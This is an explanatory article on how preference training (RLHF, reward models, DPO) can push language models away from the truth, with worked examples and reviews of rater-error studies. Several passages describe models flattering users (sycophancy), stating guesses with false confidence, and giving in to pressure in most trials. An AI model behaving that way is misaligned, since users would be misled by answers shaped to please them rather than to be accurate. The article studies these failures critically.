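# Does Training on Human Preferences Distort What Language Models Say Is True?

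## How human preferences are used to train a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers one token at a time, choosing each according to those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict existing text. They then turn it into an assistant in a stage called post-training, partly by using human preferences. People compare two or more answers to the same request and pick the best one, and training then makes answers of that kind more probable.

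Preference training is any training on people's judgements about which answers they prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a second model to predict people's choices and then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Critics object that people can like an answer that isn't true, so a model trained on what people like may drift from the truth. How far this objection holds depends a good deal on how the training works, which is easiest to follow with a single factual question: can a person standing on the Moon see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye? The correct answer is no, though many people believe otherwise.

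### From predicting text to answering questions

The first stage, pretraining, trains a base model to predict text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the total at more than ten trillion tokens, including general web pages, reference works, technical documentation and source code. Text on this scale includes encyclopaedia articles that debunk the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, and old trivia books that repeat it. Training rewards the model for predicting both well. A base model that completes a trivia-book page with "yes" is therefore predicting well, even though the answer is false.

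A base model can contain the right answer without reliably giving it. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developers may want a model to recognize a misconception that half of all people hold, but not to assert it in half of its answers. A more basic problem is that a base model may not answer at all. Given a bare question, it may well produce four more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, explains that the model was trained to continue such patterns.

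Fine-tuning on example answers deals with this. People write good responses to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned the model on roughly 13,000 prompts. For the question about the wall, a contractor might write that the wall is long but only a few metres wide, far too narrow to see from the Moon. If the contractor is wrong, the model learns to imitate the error.

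Suppose that after this stage the model answers "no" 60% of the time and "yes" 40% of the time. (These figures, and the later ones about the wall, are invented for illustration.) Preference training usually starts from this fine-tuned model, which is then called the reference model.

### Collecting the comparisons

Developers collect comparisons instead of more example answers mostly because judging an answer is easier than writing one. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as one of the core intuitions for why preference data works, and says judging is far easier for both people and AI judges.

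The developer has the model generate several answers to a prompt and shows them to a rater, a person paid to compare them. For about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine answers, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Other teams show two answers and ask how much better one is than the other, on a five- or eight-point scale. Before training, developers commonly reduce this rating to which answer the rater preferred, so each training example consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

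A rater might compare two answers to the question of whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Answer A is "No, it is much too narrow to see from that distance." Answer B is "Yes, it is the only human structure visible from the Moon." A rater who knows the facts picks A, but one who half remembers the claim from a trivia book, or finds B more interesting, picks B. Both choices produce records in the same format, with no field for whether the chosen answer is true.

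If we replace A with a third answer, "Yes, but only faintly and in good conditions," both answers on the screen are false, but the rater still has to choose one. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often not globally correct, only better than the alternatives shown, perhaps because it is clearer, safer or "less incorrect". Unlike a correctness label, which compares one answer with the facts, a preference label records which of two answers a judge preferred, so one wins and the other loses even when both are false or both are true. A model can still learn something useful from the better of two bad answers.

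### Turning choices into a score

A pile of choices cannot grade an answer that no rater has seen. For that, developers train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer changed so that it puts out a single number. The link between that number and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that A beats B is then

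P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. With equal rewards the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average, over all comparisons, of

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

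The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

Suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 70 choose A, the true answer. For this pair alone, the loss is lowest when r(A) exceeds r(B) by log(70/30), or about 0.85. If 70 had chosen B instead, the loss would be lowest when r(B) exceeds r(A) by the same amount. In the formula, the two cases differ only in which answer is labeled "chosen", so the reward estimates how raters would vote. The scores also have no natural zero, because the loss depends only on the differences between them. Ouyang and colleagues had to set one by shifting the scores so that their contractors' example answers averaged zero. The sign of a reward therefore does not indicate whether an answer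 is true.

In practice, a reward model has to generalise across prompts, so raters' choices on quite different questions affect its score for an answer about the wall. It may learn that raters like corrections that come with a reason, or that they like being agreed with. It also predicts the votes themselves imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a cross-validation test, the reward models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72% of the time and those of other raters 70% of the time. Scores are still noisy in current work. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, warns that a higher Bradley–Terry score does not always go with a better response.

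### Pushing the model towards high scores

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person needs to take part in this step, and the roughly 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels.

Left unchecked, the process would go looking for whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the objective becomes

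maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another; it is zero when the two are identical. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring responses. The number β is the optimisation pressure: a larger β makes the penalty cheaper and the push towards reward stronger. (Many papers, including both of those just mentioned, use β for the inverse quantity, so that a larger β there means a weaker push.)

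This objective has an exact ideal solution. For a prompt x and an answer y,

trained probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, training takes each answer the reference model might have given, multiplies its probability by the exponential of its reward times β, and rescales. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula in this form and note that practical algorithms approximate it when they run close to convergence on a flexible enough model. They also analyse a simpler use of the same scores, "best-of-N", where a developer leaves the language model as it is, draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. There, a larger N plays the part of a larger β.

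With the 0.85-point gap from before, the arithmetic for the wall comes out as follows.

| Reference model answers "no" | Raters' verdict | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 of 100 choose "no" | 78% "no" | 95% "no" |
| 60% | 70 of 100 choose "yes" | 39% "no" | 11% "no" |
| 99% | 70 of 100 choose "yes" | 98% "no" | 89% "no" |

The top two rows show that strong optimisation turns a 70–30 split among raters into near unanimity for whichever answer the majority preferred, instead of reproducing the split. In the bottom row, the reference model almost always gives the right answer, so a mistaken majority has little effect. Shapira and colleagues make the same point more generally: the shift almost disappears where the starting model is already confident. An answer to which the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero, however much raters would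 have liked it.

Two common variants change part of this process. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, has the same objective but uses no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly to raise the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. With AI-generated feedback, the process stays the same except that another model chooses between the answers, often using a written set of criteria.

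### Where ground truth can get in

Ground truth means the correct answer as established by something other than the rater's opinion, such as a source, a measurement or a proof. Neither the loss nor the objective includes it, but it can still affect the result by influencing which answer the rater chooses.

Truth can affect a rater's preferences most obviously through what the rater already knows. Researchers can also instruct raters to value it. For their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues defined a truthful answer as one that is accurate and does not mislead, and told raters that truth and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness for most tasks. Their instructions for the training labels put helpfulness to the user first. A rater can also check a source. Sometimes the task includes the source, as when the model summarises an article and the rater can compare the summary with the original.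 In the wall example, the rater would have to find a source.

In mathematics, Lambert notes, developers can also use a response with the correct result as the chosen one and a response with a wrong result as the rejected one, so the choice doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Training applies the same loss to these pairs as to pairs based on a rater's hunch. If the choices follow the truth, the reward will tend to follow it too, even though the loss has no special term for truth. Later steps have no independent way to correct choices that don't follow the truth. Shapira and colleagues contrast learned rewards with rewards from a unit test or a proof checker. When a test or checker favours wrong answers, somebody has specified it badly, but a learned reward that favours wrong answers may accurately reflect what raters preferred.

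### Preference training in current pipelines

In 2022, preference training was the final stage of training InstructGPT and gave the method its name. Post-training now also includes reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the outcome, for example by running tests or matching a known answer. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), training on tasks with verifiable or rubric-graded rewards is now a standard stage.

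Developers often train a model on tasks with checkable answers first and on human preferences last. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning across many task environments, then RLHF. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes Zyphra's three stages of reinforcement learning, almost entirely on verifiable reasoning, followed by a short RLHF phase aimed at chat and user interaction. NVIDIA combined the two kinds of training for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Its primary stage used verifiable rewards in 21 environments, with a reward model trained on human preference data used throughout, and then again in a separate RLHF stage at the end.

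Its larger successor, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), is more relevant to questions of truth. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist "teacher" models and had the final model learn from them. The chat teacher went through repeated rounds of RLHF. The teacher for instruction-following and factuality learned to abstain when uncertain, and NVIDIA mixed RLHF data into the same training run to preserve response quality and alignment with human preferences.

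Some developers have dropped parts of the older method. JetBrains used only verifiable rewards in the reinforcement learning for its Mellum 2 models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every training prompt had an unambiguous check, so JetBrains did not need a reward model, which would have added noise. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model and its extensive human annotation. The language model itself graded answers against rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations. The Rufus-Air recipe keeps an RLHF stage but uses an existing reward model and collects no new human labels. Cost partly explains such choices, since Lambert puts even a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000.

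Practice at the leading closed laboratories is harder to establish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 confirms that paid workers still help to improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. OpenAI lists user interactions and data from its vendors among the training material for GPT-6 Astra but does not give the share that consists of preferences. Lambert judges that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

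Even so, in the reports that do give details, programs seem to check the answers that can be checked automatically, while people or trained models judge much of the rest, including a good part of ordinary conversation. For example, a program could check a one-word answer about the Great Wall. A person or trained model would more likely judge a three-paragraph answer that explains why so many people believe the story and makes a dozen factual claims.

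## What the charge of distorted truth means and how each part can be tested

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) makes the bluntest case against preference training. DeVilling argues that raters reward answers that are helpful, comprehensive and polished, and mark down answers that admit doubt, so a model trained on their choices learns to sound as if it knows. One example is a commercial chatbot that in October 2024 gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 pm. When the user objected that it had no real-time access, it apologised and withdrew the answer. A second example, in which a coding assistant wrote confident instructions for a software library that doesn't exist, is weaker because the user's request described the library as hypothetical.

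DeVilling accuses models of "structural indifference", not of lying in the ordinary sense. DeVilling argues that training rewards models for satisfying people and that "truth carries no gradient", which means that nothing in the reward pushes the model towards an answer because it is true.

### Bullshit, labelling and honesty

The idea of indifference comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose essay *On Bullshit* separates the bullshitter from the liar. A liar has to track the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt holds that the bullshitter need not deceive anyone about the facts, but necessarily tries to hide the nature of "his enterprise", or what he is up to. A student who bluffs through a seminar to look well read is bullshitting even if every guess turns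 out right.

Language Log's post takes its title from a 2024 article in which Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply the idea to ChatGPT. They argue that a language model picks words that are likely to come next, so it has no concern for truth, and everything it writes is bullshit, even when it is correct. They are confident that this is at least "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They are more tentative about calling it "hard" bullshit, which requires something like an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing.

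Their argument is mainly about predicting text, so it applies equally to a base model that no rater has scored. If they are right, preference training did not create the indifference and at worst fails to remove it. DeVilling blames preference training itself, which implies that the same model should differ before and after that training.

*ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025) raises two objections. The first is that Frankfurt's bullshitter neglects the truth in pursuit of an ulterior motive, and the concept doesn't apply without one. An actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to truth, but isn't bullshitting. This objection counts against the word more than against the charge. DeVilling defines bullshit by how a process rewards statements, with no need for a bullshitter, and on that account the pursuit of approval takes the place of the ulterior motive. The second objection is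 more fundamental. A system can track truth indirectly, as a compass helps us find geographic north by tracking the Earth's magnetic field. The most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also completes a true sentence. If what is likely, or what people approve of, is usually true, then a design that ignores truth can still give mostly true results. But just as a navigator needs to know how far magnetic north is from geographic north, we need to know how far human approval departs from the truth.

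*Truth machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) examines how OpenAI turned truth into a labelling task when it built InstructGPT. OpenAI told its raters to favour helpful, truthful and harmless answers. Munn and colleagues argue that when such instructions don't settle a case, raters use their own judgement, and raters with different backgrounds will judge differently. They also find that the finished model mixes several standards of truth. Pretraining favours whatever many people have written, which is a consensus standard. Raters draw on what they know of the world, which brings in correspondence with reality. The instruction to be helpful adds usefulness as a third standard.

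The same sentence can be true by one of these standards and false by another. The claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon is false by correspondence, but true by consensus in any group where most people believe the myth. Whether it is true by usefulness might depend on who is asking, since a quiz contestant would do better with "yes" if the answer key repeats the myth. Munn and colleagues give the starker example of a model trained only on European texts from before 1500, which would say that the Sun goes round the Earth. Its answer would match what nearly everyone in its training data believed and still be wrong. A model trained on approval meets the consensus standard almost automatically, provided that its raters are typical, so the charge of distortion only has force if truth means correspondence.

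DeVilling also requires a speaker to have grounds for what it asserts. By this standard, the chatbot's guess about Tokyo was a bad answer even if it was right to the minute.

*AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) describes similar problems with the goal of honesty. It criticizes Anthropic's early definition, which asks a model to give accurate information, to be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and to express its uncertainty without misleading anyone. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that developers often conflate honesty with truthfulness, and that it is unclear how preference training is supposed to produce either. A reward model is meant to reduce the need for human input, so people get fewer chances to catch a false answer. They add that language models have no capacity for introspection.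 A model may write "I'm not sure" because those words are likely in that place, and it may be uncertain between several answers that are all worded with complete confidence.

The point about human input is correct but proves less than it seems to, because a reward model that has learned some signs of falsehood from raters' choices can apply them to answers that no rater sees. The point about introspection is an empirical claim that may be too strong. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) starts from research showing that a statement's truth value can be read from a model's internal representations, even though nobody trained the model on labels of true and false. This suggests that the model contains information about truth that honesty training could use, although having that information isn't the same as introspection.

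### Does truth play no part in the reward?

The strongest version of the charge is that truth has no effect on the reward. DeVilling comes close to this, writing that the preference signals contain fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth. This is true of the formulas, which have no term for truth. But the votes that go into the formulas do reflect truth when developers tell raters to mark down falsehoods and the raters can spot them.

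A small calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a share d of raters notice that one of two answers is false and vote against it. The others judge on style alone and pick the true answer with probability s. Then

share of votes for the true answer = d + (1 − d) × s

Take the Great Wall again, and suppose the false answer is the more entertaining one, so that s is only 30%. As in the earlier example, the model starts out giving the true answer 60% of the time and the optimisation pressure β is 3. (The figures are again invented.)

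| Raters who notice the falsehood and vote against it | Votes for the true answer | Reward for the true answer minus reward for the false one | True answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 | 11% |
| 20% | 44% | −0.24 | 42% |
| 50% | 65% | +0.62 | 91% |

Truth affects the reward if any raters notice the falsehood and vote against it. In the middle row, 20% of raters do so, which raises the final share of true answers from 11% to 42%. The claim that truth has no gradient is therefore false in that case. The final share is still below the initial 60%, because the other raters' preference for the false answer outweighs the votes against it. In this example, about 29% of raters would have to notice the falsehood to keep the share at 60%.

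Much of the charge therefore still holds. On questions that no rater can check in the time available, d is zero and style determines the choice. Even when InstructGPT's raters noticed an error, they could still choose the answer that contained it, because they had to put helpfulness first when labelling training data. And a rater who only checks whether an answer is right will reward a lucky guess as much as a well-grounded statement, so DeVilling's complaint about missing grounds still applies.

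The sizes of d and s in practice have to be measured, and *The Polite Liar* contains no measurements. DeVilling acknowledges that the paper is conceptual and its examples are illustrative. DeVilling claims that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one, but the 2020 paper cited for this is about training models to write summaries, which is a fairly different task from answering open factual questions.

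In a small experiment by Munn and colleagues, however, human feedback seems to have moved models towards the truth. They gave several OpenAI models the words "Two plus two equals" 100 times each and allowed one word in reply. Among the models without human feedback, the larger ones answered "five" more often, up to a quarter of the time. With one exception, the models trained with human feedback never did. ChatGPT never did either, though it correctly replied "Five" when asked what the Party announces in Orwell's *1984*. But everyone can check this sum, so d is close to 100%, and we can infer little from the result about questions that raters find hard.

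### Six claims in one charge

The more specific complaints are easy to confuse, because several different faults can produce the same false sentence. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Preference training might have damaged the model's knowledge, so that no prompt could get the right answer. Or the model might still "believe" the right answer but give the wrong one because people like it better. ("Believe" is shorthand here for what a model represents internally as true, or answers consistently when nothing favours a different reply.) Or the model might lean only slightly towards "yes" but state it without any doubt, which is DeVilling's main complaint.

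Or the user may have mentioned reading this in a childhood book, and the model agreed, though it would have told anyone else "no". This is sycophancy. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues trace it partly to preference training, because assuming the user is right is an easy way to seem helpful and harmless.

Other questions have no agreed answer. If a user asks whether a government should tax inheritance more heavily, for example, a model might answer as its raters or its makers would. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point out that hiring raters worldwide does not remove this risk, because raters have reason to give the judgements they expect a largely American, or at least Western, employer to want. Finally, some critics hold that a model trained on human judgement cannot surpass the people who judge it. The reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make the general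 case for this view.

| Claim about preference training | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows less | Correct answers that the model could give before training are now out of reach, whatever the prompt and however many attempts it gets | The answers come back with a different prompt, more attempts or a reading of the model's internal states |
| It says what it does not believe | The model asserts one thing while its internal states, or its answers in neutral settings, point to another, and does so more often after training | Its false statements match what it represents as true, or mismatches are no more common than before |
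| Its confidence misleads | Statements worded as certain are wrong more often than the wording suggests, and the gap widens with training | Certain wording goes with high accuracy and doubtful wording with low accuracy, at least as well as before |
| It defers to the user | The answer changes when the user's stated opinion changes and the evidence does not, and more so after training | The answer stays the same until the user offers a good argument or new facts |
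| It settles disputed questions as its raters or makers would | Training the same model with different raters or different instructions gives different verdicts | The verdicts do not depend on the choice of raters, or the model describes the dispute without taking a side |
| It cannot surpass its raters | On questions with known answers, a model trained only on raters' choices never becomes more accurate than the raters | Training on those choices alone makes the model right where the raters usually go wrong |

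A test of confidence has to look at the words that users read. DeVilling imagines a model that gives 50 trivia answers, each with an internal confidence of 70%, and gets 35 of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it phrases all 50 as "The answer is X", readers can't tell that three in ten are wrong. A hedge may also reveal nothing about the model's internal probabilities, as Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues remark about "I'm not sure". DeVilling proposes a ratio of expressed confidence to supporting evidence, which should be close to one, but admits that nobody has a good way to measure the evidence.

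The claim that a model cannot surpass its raters is also ambiguous, because "its raters" can mean each rater or the whole group. In the first version of the Great Wall example, 70 of 100 raters chose the true answer, and strong optimisation produced a model that gave it 95% of the time. That model is more reliable than a typical rater because training follows the majority, and individual mistakes largely cancel out as long as they are scattered. When most raters share a misconception, the same procedure makes the model more consistently wrong than any one of them is likely to be. A fair test would therefore use questions on which raters tend to make the same mistake.

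### Further from the truth than what?

Most of these tests compare a model before and after preference training, and the result depends heavily on which model is used as the baseline. A base model imitates what people write, including their errors, so it isn't an undistorted starting point.

The classic demonstration is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. It tests for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because it has learned its training text well and they are likely given that text. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3, a base model of the time, answered "You smash a mirror," which is true but uninformative. The largest version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

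Larger models were usually less truthful, and the largest model in one family scored 17% worse than one a sixtieth of its size. To check whether odd wording explained the failures, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. The larger models did better on those versions, as expected. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the results. The models they tested are long out of date, but the reason for their errors still applies to any model that learns by predicting human text.

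The same study shows why no single number can represent the base model. Lin and colleagues varied the introductory text before the questions they gave the largest GPT-3, without changing the model itself.

| Introductory text | True answers | Informative answers | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that encouraged falsehood | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |
| Standard question-and-answer format | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
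| One that encouraged truthfulness | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

If a preference-trained model scored 40% for truth on these questions, a defender could say that training had doubled the base model's score and a critic could say that it had cut the score by a third, because each could use a different GPT-3 score as the baseline. Joshi and colleagues hypothesise that base models vary this much because their training text comes from both truthful and untruthful kinds of writers, each with recognisable features, and a model learns to infer which kind it is imitating. If so, preference training could raise or lower the share of true statements by changing which kind of writer the model imitates, without adding or removing any knowledge.

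The table also shows the benchmark's best-known weakness. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that only ever said "No comment" would score 100%. Encouraging GPT-3 to be truthful raised its truthfulness score by almost 38 percentage points, but the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only about three, so most of the gain came from saying less. If a comparison reports only truthfulness, a model that is merely more cautious can therefore appear better informed.

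Lin and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Two outside researchers disagreed with their answer key on 6% to 7% of the questions they checked, although Lin and colleagues suspect that haste explains some of the disagreement. The human score of 94% comes from a single participant with internet access. The questions are short and did not come from real users, so the benchmark does not measure truthfulness in long answers or extended conversations.

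The choice of questions can also bias before-and-after comparisons. Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the 817 questions by testing candidates on the largest GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right. This makes GPT-3 look worse than it would on a fresh set, and can make a later model look better simply because it differs from GPT-3. GPT-3's average truth score was 0.28 on the unfiltered questions and 0.21 overall. InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3, later did better on the benchmark. Some of that improvement may have come from this selection, and some from the earlier fine-tuning on example answers.

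Researchers can test a claim about what preference training does by comparing the trained model with its reference model, the version from just before that training. They can give both models the same questions with the same introductory text, and count refusals separately from correct answers. This is hard for outsiders to do with a current commercial model, because developers mix preference training with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and rarely release the versions in between.

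Testing some of the claims requires an additional comparison. To test for deference, researchers can compare a model's answer when the user has expressed an opinion with its answer when the user has not. For disputed questions, they can compare the model with a copy trained on other people's choices. To test the claim that a model cannot surpass its raters, they can compare its answers with the raters' own answers to the same questions.

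## Examining the preference data: who judges, by what rules, and what they can check

In preference training, the only information about truth comes from the answers raters choose, so a search for distortion should start with the raters. An auditor can ask what instructions they had, whether they could tell true answers from false ones, and how the developer handled their disagreements. Developers rarely publish enough to answer all these questions for a current model, so most of the evidence comes from older systems and from experiments that imitate the labelling work.

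### What raters are told to reward

OpenAI ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in InstructGPT's final evaluations, but not in its training labels. Ouyang and colleagues explain that this order would have been hard to use in training because OpenAI would have had to decide when the model should refuse a request, and the model might have learned to refuse innocent ones. The reward model therefore learned a different ranking of values from the one used in the evaluations, so the evaluation instructions alone give the wrong idea of what the training rewarded.

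The evaluation instructions explain truthfulness mostly through examples. A summary should not add details that are missing from the original, and an answer should not state clear falsehoods or leave a false premise uncorrected. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, "It's not totally clear" counts as a bad answer, because she never did.

Even these stricter instructions let a rater choose the less truthful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. A rater could reasonably prefer a lively, useful history of the Great Wall that mentions the myth that it is visible from the Moon over a dull history without errors.

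OpenAI also chose its raters without directly testing their factual knowledge. It tested how well applicants flagged sensitive speech, how closely their rankings agreed with those of its researchers, and how well they answered sensitive prompts. It also asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The ranking test may have picked out some careful fact-checkers. Of the 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey, about nine in ten had a university degree, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

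Later guidelines are stricter about honesty than InstructGPT's, which had raters weigh truth against helpfulness case by case. By February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, included a general rule that the assistant should not mislead the user. It also states that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question. But these rules describe a good answer, and raters also need to know which of two flawed answers to pick and how long to spend checking them.

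### Whether raters can spot a false answer

Telling raters to reward truth does little if they miss the errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined this in two experiments. In the first, one group of crowdworkers marked 900 answers (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) for ten kinds of error, while a separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors, and errors that misrepresented the information in the request, lowered it much less.

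Hosking and colleagues also planted some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less accurate than usual, yet the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an overall opinion of an answer and then find errors to match it.

In the second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors as before. Hosking and colleagues then carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures exclude refusals.

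| Style of answer | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |

Going by the crowdworkers' marks alone, a developer would conclude that assertive answers are the most accurate and cautious ones the least. The researchers' checks give the opposite order. (The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.)

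The last column gives a rough estimate of d, the share of raters who notice that an answer is false. In the invented Great Wall example, about 29% of raters had to notice the falsehood to keep training from making the model less accurate. The share is below 29% for ordinary and assertive answers and well above it for cautious ones. The comparison is loose, because the crowdworkers' marks combine several people's judgements and include false alarms, and the researchers checked only some of the answers. These crowdworkers were also told to look for errors, so raters who only have to say which answer is better probably notice fewer.

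Crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do it. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay came to just over £13 an hour, which leaves less than three minutes per pair. In that time they had to read the prompt and both answers and check each answer for at least seven kinds of error, and few people could also verify a dozen claims.

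Hosking and colleagues concede that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. The models they tested date from 2023, and current models make different mistakes, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But the gap arose because checking a claim takes much longer than reading it, which is still true and may matter more as the remaining errors become subtler.

In the same study, crowdworkers who marked specific errors before giving an overall score let those errors affect the score more than people who only gave a score. This suggests that a developer can make truth count for more just by asking about it first, at least for the errors that raters can find.

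Raters can disagree about factual errors even when they have the source in front of them, as they do when judging a summary. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) reports how well crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test agreed on factual errors in summaries. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.56 for errors that add information from outside the source, but only 0.19 for errors that distort what the source contains. For example, if an article explains that astronauts in low orbit can sometimes photograph the Great Wall, and the summary says that astronauts on the Moon can, raters may well disagree about whether the summary is wrong.

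Giving judges a search engine seems to help more than adding more judges. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model split long answers into individual claims and check each one with Google searches. Its verdicts matched those of crowdworkers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with the model in 76. Because they examined only disagreements, they would not have found errors that the model and the crowdworkers both missed.

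### Mistakes that cancel out and mistakes that add up

How much a rater's mistake matters depends on whether other raters make the same one. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters would choose the true answer, but each vote has a probability c of going down the wrong way round through carelessness. Then

recorded share for the true answer = 0.7 × (1 − c) + 0.3 × c

With c at 10%, the share falls from 70% to 66%, and with c at 30%, it falls to 58%. The true answer's lead in reward shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66 and then to 0.32, but the true answer stays ahead until c reaches 50%. Until then, careless errors weaken the signal without reversing it. Collecting more votes offsets much of the loss, but more votes from similar raters do not correct a misconception they share.

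In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the effect of careless labeling errors by flipping random labels in a public Anthropic dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, then training reward models of two sizes on it. The average gap in reward between chosen and rejected answers halved once about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, and about 33% for the larger. The usual quality check, which measures how often the reward model puts a pair in the right order, fell by less than one percentage point with 10% of the labels flipped. Flipping labels only on the closest pairs did far more damage than flipping the same number on clear ones. This is a concern for factual questions, since a plain true answer and a polished false one could easily make a close pair.

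In the same study, 50 participants compared pairs of AI answers and picked the better one. In four trials each, the researchers then showed them the answer they had rejected, described it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness". The participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant chose an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

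Wu concludes that preferences take shape partly while people are being asked about them, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. Developers do not normally swap raters' choices, and the participants had already chosen before the swap. They also could no longer see both answers, so some of them may have forgotten which was which. The result does undermine the practice of asking raters to explain their choices as a check on quality. If people can write a fluent defence of an answer they rejected, a written reason is weak evidence that they checked anything. A figure that Wu mentions in passing is more worrying for the labels themselves. The participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%.

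Replacing human judges with AI is not an obvious remedy. Wu told 15 language models that they had picked the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine of them almost always objected, but some seemed to rely on rereading their own explanation. When Wu left that explanation out of the conversation, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 52% of the time instead of 1.5%. When Wu described the models' choices correctly but pressed them to change their minds, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

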